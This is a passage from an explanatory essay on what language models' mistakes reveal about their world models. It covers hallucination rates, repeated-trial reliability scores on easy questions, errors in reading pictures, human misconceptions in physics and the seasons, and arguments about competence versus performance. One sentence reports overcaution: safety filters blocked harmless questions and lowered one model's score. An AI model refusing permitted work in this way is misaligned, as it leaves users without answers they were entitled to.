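| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
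| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the worst rate in the table, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A model that answers many questions correctly can still have a high rate because few questions remain in the denominator, as an example with two imaginary models, each given 100 questions, shows.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of attempted answers that are right |
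|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, seldom declines | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 94% |
| Knows little, often declines | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 71% |

The first model gives fewer false answers in total, and its answers are more reliable, but its hallucination rate is six times as high. The two rates are also measured on different questions, because each depends only on the questions that model can't answer. For a knowledgeable model, these are few and probably the most obscure.

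*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current ranking, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to the remaining 9% of questions, that rate would rise to 100% without any more false answers. Under Artificial Analysis' weights, its overall score would also fall, since it would gain 0.9 points for accuracy and lose about 2.1 for its hallucination rate. One of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions.

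Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answers to 90 questions and 10% sure of its answers to the other 10. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it should answer the 90 and decline the 10. It would get 72 right and 18 wrong, so its hallucination rate would be 64%, or 18 of the 28 questions it didn't answer correctly. Some wrong answers will be reasonable bets and others will repeat mistakes in the training text, so the rate reflects more than a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which is how Artificial Analysis describes it.

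The rate is more informative when two models have similar accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have declined or only partly answered many questions that GPT-5.6 Sol would have got wrong. Net scores have also risen. In November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions.

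These results suggest that developers can reduce hallucinations even while most public tests reward guessing. They don't show whether a model that declines more often has become better at identifying questions it would get wrong or just declines more questions of every kind. To find out, a tester would also have to check how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

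## Elementary questions asked repeatedly

A model can also answer a question correctly on one try and get it wrong on another. GPT-5, for example, recommended driving to the car wash on only seven of Opper's ten runs. Reliability means being right every time, across repeated tries and small variations of a question. Most published scores don't measure reliability, because they report only the share of questions a model gets right on a single try.

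In November 2026, Google researchers asked 18 models 544 easy questions, six times each, without web search or other tools (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*).

### How Google wrote the questions

The team began with mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit after new models came out. They grouped the mistakes under 23 skills, such as counting objects, sorting lists and tracking an object through a series of moves, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and to solve without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five existing models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

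The team then wrote variants of each question that tested the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If fewer than three solved it, the team dropped the whole family, meaning the original and its variants. An audit removed another 115 families, mostly because a question was ambiguous or its official answer was wrong. That left 136 families of four questions each, covering 20 of the skills. To limit contamination, Google published only 112 of the 544 questions.

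One of the published families tests whether a model can identify colours in a picture of multicoloured lettering.

| Picture | What the model has to list | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | The colour of the second letter of each word, ignoring one-letter words | red, green, purple, orange, green, red |
| A neon sign | The colour of the third letter of each word | green, yellow, white, blue, blue |
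| A phrase | The colour of every vowel | red, blue, green, black |
| A whiteboard | The colour of the second consonant of each word | green, red, blue, green, blue |

All four people solved the original question, about the sentence. Several models failed the one about the neon sign.

About 42% of the questions have no picture. Some of these are famous riddles with a key condition changed. In a made-up example, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for all of them, so one crossing is enough. In the classic puzzle, the boat holds only the farmer and one item, and seven crossings are needed. A model relying on recall would answer seven.

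### Scores for four tries and for sixteen

Kelly and colleagues report two scores for each question besides ordinary accuracy, which they call pass@1. The score pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are right. They estimate both from the six answers they collected. If $c$ of the six are right, and we draw four of the six at random, then

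$$\text{pass@4} = 1 - \binom{6-c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}4} = \binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}$$

where $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ is the number of ways to choose four answers from six.

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
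| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family versions cover four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 tries in all. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all of them are:

$$\text{family pass@4} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{4}\big(1 - \text{pass@4}_j\big) \qquad\qquad \text{family pass\^{}4} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass\^{}4}_j$$

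Family pass^4 is a strict measure. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, its score for that family is one third. If it always gets three questions right and always gets the fourth wrong, its family pass^4 is zero but its family pass@4 is 100%.

### Why 97.8% on one try goes with 92.4% on sixteen

A model with a 98% chance of being right on each try, independently of the others, would get 16 in a row right about 72% of the time ($0.98^{16}$). GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so the same calculation gives 70%. Its actual family pass^4 was 92.4%, the highest of the 18 models.

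The calculation is too pessimistic because GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions. A model that always fails 11 of the 544 questions and never fails the others is right 98% of the time. If those 11 questions belong to different families, the model fails 11 families and passes the other 125, which is 92% of all families.

GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this pattern. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so there were very few questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. These figures imply about 11 questions that it never, or almost never, got right.

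| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 if all 16 tries were independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 34% | 73.7% |
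| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 1% | 25.6% |

Most of the other models were less consistent. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong on one to five tries.

Across all the models, 95% of failures were wrong answers. Some of the others happened because safety filters blocked harmless questions, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 by 4.4 points. A blocked answer matters to users, but we can't tell from it how well the model understood the question.

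As with SaliTrap's impossible errands, these percentages don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the team kept only questions that a model had failed. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing the questions, which makes comparisons among those models fairer. The team could keep a question that only the weakest model on the panel had failed, which helps explain why the best models now answer nearly all of them correctly.

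### Errors in reading pictures

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Of 303 miscounts, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Objects that overlapped or were partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused errors.

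A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%, so the figure doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. But 58% of the questions include a picture, so it's unsurprising that most errors are visual. The figure also reflects weak models more than strong ones, because the two weakest of the 18 produced about a third of all the wrong answers and the five strongest about 9%.

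A visual error is poor evidence about whether a model knows how the world works. One published question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A model that answers five, when the correct answer is four, may still know why hot coffee steams and what happens to the steam as the coffee cools. It has misread how things are arranged in the picture. Any prediction that depends on the number of hot mugs would then also be wrong, even if the model knows a lot about coffee.

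Another 8% of the wrong answers either gave the solution to the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors are much closer to the failures on altered physics problems, because the changed detail was in the question and the model's answer didn't depend on it. Their share might have been larger if the test had included more riddles.

The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reordering a list. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the right result step by step, so it could do the task, but it then wrote a different final answer.

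### What extra reasoning improves

Models did much better on text when they reasoned for longer before answering, but only a little better on pictures. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Across the 18 models, the higher setting added 28.5 percentage points on questions with strict formatting or wording constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures.

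This difference makes sense because a model that has to reverse a word can write out its letters first, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Writing more doesn't give a model a better view of a picture, and it may even reason itself out of a correct first impression. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's family pass^4 on vision tasks was 62.1% at low effort and 47.9% at its highest setting, though each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points.

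Extra reasoning mainly made GPT-6.2 Astra's answers more consistent. At both low and high effort, it answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but at low effort it answered only 90.7% correctly all four times (pass^4). Reasoning for longer removed nearly all of its occasional errors without reducing the share of questions it almost never got right.

### Scale AI's test of what a picture implies

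Questions about what a picture implies are far harder for models than most of Google's questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a person has stopped running after a bus. The company Scale AI built the test with Elorian. Reviewers threw out about 85% of the draft questions, often because the questions tested only eyesight or had debatable answers.

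People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6%, although it was right on 96.8% of single tries at Google's questions. A later ranking by Scale Labs puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it could not have guessed most of its right answers from the wording.

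Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, in which they include judging size, shape and direction. They attribute 41% to not inferring something the picture doesn't show, and 5% to faulty reasoning from correctly identified facts. On questions about what an object can be used for or whether an action is feasible, 62% of failures came from misjudging size or fit.

The 41% is more relevant to world models than the errors on Google's test, because it includes failures to work out past events, hidden quantities and people's motives. But the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. To judge whether a car will fit into a gap, a model needs to see the gap, estimate its length and know roughly how long a car is, and a mistake in any of these could lead to a wrong answer. The test behind the 41% also marks an answer right only if it meets every item on a checklist, which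 is a stricter standard than a question that asks for a count of mugs.

### Questions that people find hard

People make mistakes on Google's questions too. On the 136 original questions that the team kept, people's single attempts were right 90.8% of the time. The top 12 models all did slightly better on single attempts at the full set. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the team had already removed every question that two or more of the four people got wrong.

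Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same question repeatedly or give them the variants, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If a person made random slips at the observed rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. That figure is probably too low for a careful person, who could check a count or reread a sentence, but it is still a reason not to assume that people would score 100%.

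People and models differed more in which questions they got wrong. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76% right) and best on vision tasks (84%). Models did the reverse, with 98% right on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision. Across 19 of the narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no relation. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest, but counting objects, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest skills.

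The human figures cover all 315 original questions that people attempted, but the model figures cover only the 136 that remained, so the percentages aren't comparable. The order of the categories is more reliable, because the five models used during the writing showed the same order on all 315.

Some of the reversal may come from how the team chose the questions. An ordinary cluttered photograph often makes a model miscount. To make a model fail on text, a writer may need a longer, fiddlier task, on which people also make mistakes. One draft question asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four people left out a letter or added one. A sample of everyday questions might therefore show a weaker reversal.

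How easy a task is for people is a bad predictor of how easy it is for a model. A person who can't count the mugs on a table probably can't do a long logical deduction either, since people learn to count first. But a model's failure to count the mugs is almost no evidence about whether it can do the deduction.

### Whether a failure means a missing ability

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. They point out that the top 12 models solved between 99.3% and 100% of families at least once in 16 tries. That is a very low bar, since someone guessing at random among four directions would succeed at least once 99% of the time. With its reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 89% of families at least once, though it was right on only 38% of single tries.

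The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. A model that lacks the skill a family tests should fail most of that family's four questions. Yet for the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed just one question and got the other three right on all six tries. Some of this would happen by chance, since a model that failed 8% of questions at random would fail only one question in 88% of its failing families. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing another in the same family. The correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 1 would mean that the model always passed or failed a family's questions together.

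So the models don't usually lack a whole skill such as counting or judging directions, but they may lack something narrower. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures in 324 tries. Random lapses would be spread more evenly, so something about that variant must be hard for models in general, even though an audit found that it tested the same skill as the others and had a clear answer. For example, models with no good way of representing partly hidden objects would fail a picture in which one key covers another and pass three in which the keys lie apart. That would be a missing ability, but the low correlation within families would hide it.

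If a model gets the same question right on some tries and wrong on others, that is clearer evidence that it has an ability but applies it unevenly, at least when a lucky guess is unlikely. For example, a model is unlikely to list five colours in the right order by chance. A correct count is weaker evidence, because a model that sometimes answers four mugs and sometimes five will be right about half the time without having counted them properly.

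Questions that a model gets wrong every time are harder to interpret, and these account for nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures. Researchers could investigate them by describing the picture in words and asking again. If the model then answered correctly, it had trouble reading the picture. If it still failed, it probably lacked some knowledge or was following a shortcut, and further variants of the question could show which.

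Even a complete explanation of these failures would not show how well models represent physical events, because few of the questions are about such events. Only four of the 136 families test common sense and basic physics, and two test cause and effect, so a model could fail all six and still pass 96% of the families.

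## What a wrong answer can and cannot show

The systems described so far went wrong for different reasons. The table compares their errors and gives the best-supported cause of each.

| Case | Got right | Got wrong | Best-supported cause | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash | What happens at a car wash | Advised walking there | A short distance outweighs the need for the car | Varying the distance |
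| Altered physics problems | The textbook version | A version the usual method doesn't fit | A familiar method used outside its range | Traps with a predicted wrong answer |
| Orbits | Planets' positions | The force on a planet | Training rewarded only positions | Fine-tuning on a few known forces |
| Othello | Legal moves | Telling boards apart in a new task | The network carries over mainly what decides the legal moves | Random labels for boards |
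| Manhattan | Legal turns | Treating routes to one place alike | Inconsistent tracking of the taxi's position | Comparing continuations, forcing detours |
| Invented facts | Widely reported facts | Rare facts | Missing information, and grading that rewards guessing | Penalties for wrong answers |
| Elementary questions | Logical deductions | Counts and positions in pictures | Misreading the picture | Repeated tries and variants |

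Only the invented answers come mainly from not knowing particular facts. In the car wash and physics cases, many of the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it.

### The argument from error

People often draw a much broader conclusion from mistakes like these:

1. A system with a world model would not make this mistake.
2. The system made this mistake.
3. Therefore, the system has no world model.

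The conclusion follows if both premises are true. We can seldom doubt that the system made the mistake, so the argument depends on the claim that a world model would have prevented it. We can test that claim on people, who have some internal picture of how objects move.

In a 1980 paper in *Science*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reports that one experiment used 47 students, of whom 15 had never taken a physics course, 22 had taken one in high school and 10 had taken at least one in college. The diagrams showed balls moving along curves, and the students had to draw each ball's path once nothing forced it to curve. The right answer was always a straight line, but 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube and 30% for a ball whirled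 on a string. Some explained that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually wear off, much as medieval scholars believed.

The same people can do much better when the object is familiar. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed 80 students a spiral tube lying flat on a table. 53 students correctly drew a straight path for water flowing out of the tube, but only 31 did so for a ball. Getting the water question right first didn't reliably help with the ball. Among the students who were right about the water, 58% of those who answered that question first were also right about the ball, compared with 37% of those who started with the ball, but with so few students that difference could be chance.

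Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people first look for a relevant memory, such as water from a garden hose, and use their general beliefs about motion only if they find none. In a second experiment, one student who had taken two years of high school physics and got As drew straight paths for the water and for a bullet from a curved gun barrel, but a curved path for the ball. The form of the question matters too. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the correct path when they saw the object moving than when they saw still pictures.

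In the film *A Private Universe* (Schneps and Sadler, 1988), graduating Harvard students confidently repeat a well-known misconception about the seasons, that it is warmer when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The Earth is actually closest in early January, and its distance varies by only about 3%. Summer is hot because the Earth's axis is tilted, which gives each hemisphere in turn longer days and a higher Sun. The astronomy columnist Mammana (2026) writes that 21 of the 23 students, staff and alumni interviewed did not know the cause of the seasons. However, the interviewers also asked about the phases of the Moon, and the count probably covers both questions. The answers shown also may not be typical, because filmmakers have a reason to keep the funniest ones.

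A proper survey, Nazé and Fontaine's *An astronomical survey conducted in Belgium* (2013), found much the same misconception among 667 members of the public and 2,589 students. Half of them said summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Yet about 80% of the public and 70% of the students answered correctly about the seasons in the United States or Australia. If distance caused the seasons, Australia would have summer at the same time as Belgium. More than half of those who knew the seasons overseas still gave the distance explanation, as did half of the students who had said that the distance never changes.

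The argument fails as stated, because someone can have a world model and still make an elementary mistake about the world, as half of these Belgians did. A narrower version works better, which is that the people who blamed the distance were not answering from an accurate and consistent picture of the Earth's orbit, even though they knew several facts that belong in one. Similarly, when a model recommends walking to the car wash, the need for the car did not determine its answer.

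The comparison with people doesn't show that language models have world models. We credit people with one because of everything else they do, such as catching balls and finding their way home, so a language model needs evidence of its own. But the comparison does correct the common mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term anthropofabulation for judging nonhuman performance this way.

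### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists commonly distinguish competence from performance to describe someone who knows more than their answers show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to express it. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

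The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies who drop their toys might not know that things fall, or they might have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore measured how long babies looked at a scene, which requires no skill with the hands. The babies stared longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

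The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Even without the obstacle of speech, he learned only some signs and short phrases, and never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers are quick to say a language model's right answer might be recall, but slow to consider that a wrong answer might hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can keep a model from showing an ability it has.

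- **Extra demands.** A test can require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. When asked to choose between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", a model has to judge grammar explicitly. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences often reveals better knowledge of grammar.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the glow sticks were too big. With few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks".
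- **Interference.** A small network trained on a form of clock arithmetic developed a general method for adding, but for a while its memorized answers to old sums still spoiled its answers to new ones.

One objection is that a defender can excuse any failure by blaming the wording, the tokens or a lack of time to reason. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute of this kind about letter puzzles. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. A critic could answer that keeping track of the places is part of solving the puzzle.

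The explanation is just an excuse unless it identifies an obstacle and predicts that removing it will restore the right answers. For instance, a model should solve the scrambled puzzles once it has a counting tool. The babies passed a test of this kind, but Nim failed one. The remedy also mustn't give away the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got the car wash question right when it had to write down its task before giving advice. It received no new facts, so its original failure was at least partly one of performance. Telling a model that the car has to be there is a worse test, because the question is meant to check whether the model notices this.

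A model's competence is also of limited use to someone who needs a right answer. A user who follows its advice to walk to the car wash arrives without the car, even if the model answers other questions about car washes correctly.

### How much evidence one error provides

Suppose a question includes a misleading detail, such as a short distance, and a model gives the wrong answer that the detail seems to suggest. The model may use the relevant fact but make random errors, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but let the misleading detail override it. The table gives made-up probabilities of a wrong answer to a question with two options.

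| Explanation | With the misleading detail | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random lapses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Missing fact | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Detail overrides the fact | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A model that lacks the fact does no better than guess once the misleading detail is gone, so it is wrong half the time. By Bayes' rule, evidence $E$ changes the odds between two explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, like this:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

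The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If a tester picks one question in advance and the model gets it wrong, that error is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely under a missing fact or an overriding detail as under random lapses. The error is equally likely under the first two explanations (a ratio of 1), so it doesn't help us choose between them.

A viral error is weaker evidence still, because people choose which answers to post. Suppose 100 people each ask a question like this and post the answer only if it is wrong. If the model only lapses at random, 10% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. The chance is also practically 1 under the other two explanations, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the post is almost no evidence for any of the three explanations over the others.

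Now suppose the tester writes ten new variants and predicts the wrong answers beforehand. The model gives the predicted answer to eight of them. After the tester removes the misleading detail, the model gets only one of the ten wrong. The ratio in favour of an overriding detail over random lapses is

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.1^8 \times 0.9^2} \approx 830{,}000$$

This comes from the answers with the detail, because the two explanations make the same prediction once it is gone. The answers without the detail favour an overriding detail over a missing fact:

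$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^9}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40$$

The better experiment therefore provides strong evidence of a fault, but also evidence that the model doesn't lack the fact. This is far from showing that it has no world model.

The figure of 830,000 holds only if the variants are independent. If they all share some quirk that leads the model to get them all right or all wrong, they count as one question and the ratio falls back to 8. The tester also has to remove the misleading detail without adding a clue to the right answer. Moving the car wash 100 kilometres away adds such a clue, because people drive that far for any errand.

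Matching a predicted error can be stronger evidence when the answer is a number. In the problem of the two balls that should just miss, fewer than 2% of randomly spread errors would have matched the predicted value. If the usual method always produces that value, each match is more than 50 times as likely when the model uses that method as when it errs at random.

Song and colleagues observe that research on reasoning failures typically starts with simple, intuitive tests and then moves to larger, systematic ones. Viral errors are useful at the start because they suggest what to test. The larger tests should use new questions, since researchers already know that models fail the viral one.

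### Form without meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside language and the text alone doesn't contain that connection. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. Then a bear chases the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

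Bender and Koller's argument is about what text can teach, so it doesn't depend on any particular wrong answer. The Othello network is a good reply to it, because that network recovered the board from lists of moves and used it to choose legal moves. Bender and Koller could answer that the moves completely determine an Othello board, so the network only found more structure in the text. That is a fair point about Othello, but many current models also train on pictures and on feedback from running code, so the argument no longer describes them exactly.

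The position is hardest to defend for the unpublished physics problems, in which GPT-6 Astra adapted known formulas to new conditions. If the octopus gave sound advice about 49 out of 50 unfamiliar emergencies, we could still say that it didn't know what "bear" meant, but saying so would no longer help us decide when to distrust its advice.

### No robust world models

Kreinin (2025), in *LLMs aren’t world models*, uses errors to argue that language models don't model the world. Kreinin played chess against a language model and deliberately chose weak moves, which would seldom have appeared in its training text. By about move 10, the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a second game, a year or two later, a model lost track of the board by move 9. Kreinin concludes that language models have not learned that making legal moves requires knowing where the pieces are. Marcus (2025),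 in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, also uses chess, noting that models can state the rules and still break them.

Two games are a small sample, but they are better evidence than a viral post, because Kreinin expected beforehand that unfamiliar moves would cause trouble. Another of Kreinin's examples concerns image editing. When a partly transparent layer covers an opaque one, the program mixes their colours:

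$$c = \alpha\, c_{\text{top}} + (1 - \alpha)\, c_{\text{bottom}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the opacity of the top layer. For example, half-transparent black over white gives grey. A model told Kreinin that the normal blending mode uses no formula and that the colours don't interact.

Kreinin accepts that a better prompt would produce a correct explanation, but says this shows only that the model can put the right words after the question. If we treat right answers as only words and wrong answers as evidence that the model lacks knowledge, no result could count against Kreinin's claim. Excusing every failure as a matter of performance has the same fault.

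Kreinin also considers the objection that people make mistakes too, and replies that a person who gave this answer would get no marks. That is true, but the mark doesn't show what caused the error. Kreinin adds that people would do well enough at their jobs if offered a million dollars to get things right. The money may prevent careless mistakes, but it probably wouldn't have helped the Belgians who had the wrong explanation of the seasons.

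The word "robust" makes the position easier to defend. Kreinin accepts that language models learn some things about the world, though only by accident, and denies that anyone can rely on this. The Manhattan networks and the two-ball problem fit this view well. The Othello network fits it worst, since its internal board still guided its moves on boards that no legal game could produce. The paired questions also fit poorly, because the best models responded to the hidden constraint about as consistently as people did.

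Kreinin's predictions have had mixed results. One was that language models would never handle large code bases autonomously. Less than a year later, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. Claude did the work with one engineer supervising, which was not fully autonomous but much closer than Kreinin expected. Kreinin also predicted that models would keep failing basic questions in subjects they can teach. They still do, though the best ones now fail far fewer.

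### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's false statements because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

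The first stage of training supports the view that language models are indifferent to truth, because it rewards likely text, but later training often rewards correct answers. The mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar names also counts against this view. The mechanism is crude, but it would serve no purpose in a system completely indifferent to truth.

Hicks and colleagues' account explains invented birthdays and dissertation titles well. It explains much less about the car wash error, where most of the individual statements were true and the models went wrong by giving too little weight to the need for the car. It also doesn't fit miscounted objects well, because many of the counts were off by only one, which looks more like a failed attempt to count than indifference to the number.

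### Patchy models

A more sympathetic view is that a language model contains accurate representations of some matters and rough rules for others, and that these can compete. Part of the case for it comes from Millière and Rathkopf, who argue that we should judge competence by how general and flexible a system's method is, not by how closely it resembles a human's. By this standard, a network is competent at addition if it has learned a general method, even one no human uses, but not if it has only memorized a long list of sums.

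On this view, it isn't contradictory for a model to be able to solve research problems in physics but not count mugs in a photograph. The contrast seems strange because people's abilities tend to go together. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we can infer a person's general ability from one impressive performance but can't do the same for a machine. If a machine's success at one task reveals little about its other abilities, its failure at a task should reveal little about them too.

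Of the four positions, this one fits the most cases, partly because a patchy model is compatible with any mixture of right and wrong answers. The view isn't very useful unless people use it to predict where a model will fail, as the researchers who wrote the physics traps did. It is weakest on the original orbit transformer, because nobody has shown that this network used either Newton's law or Kepler's ellipses. Until someone finds out what it did use, calling it a partial model of the solar system adds nothing to the observation that it predicts where planets go.
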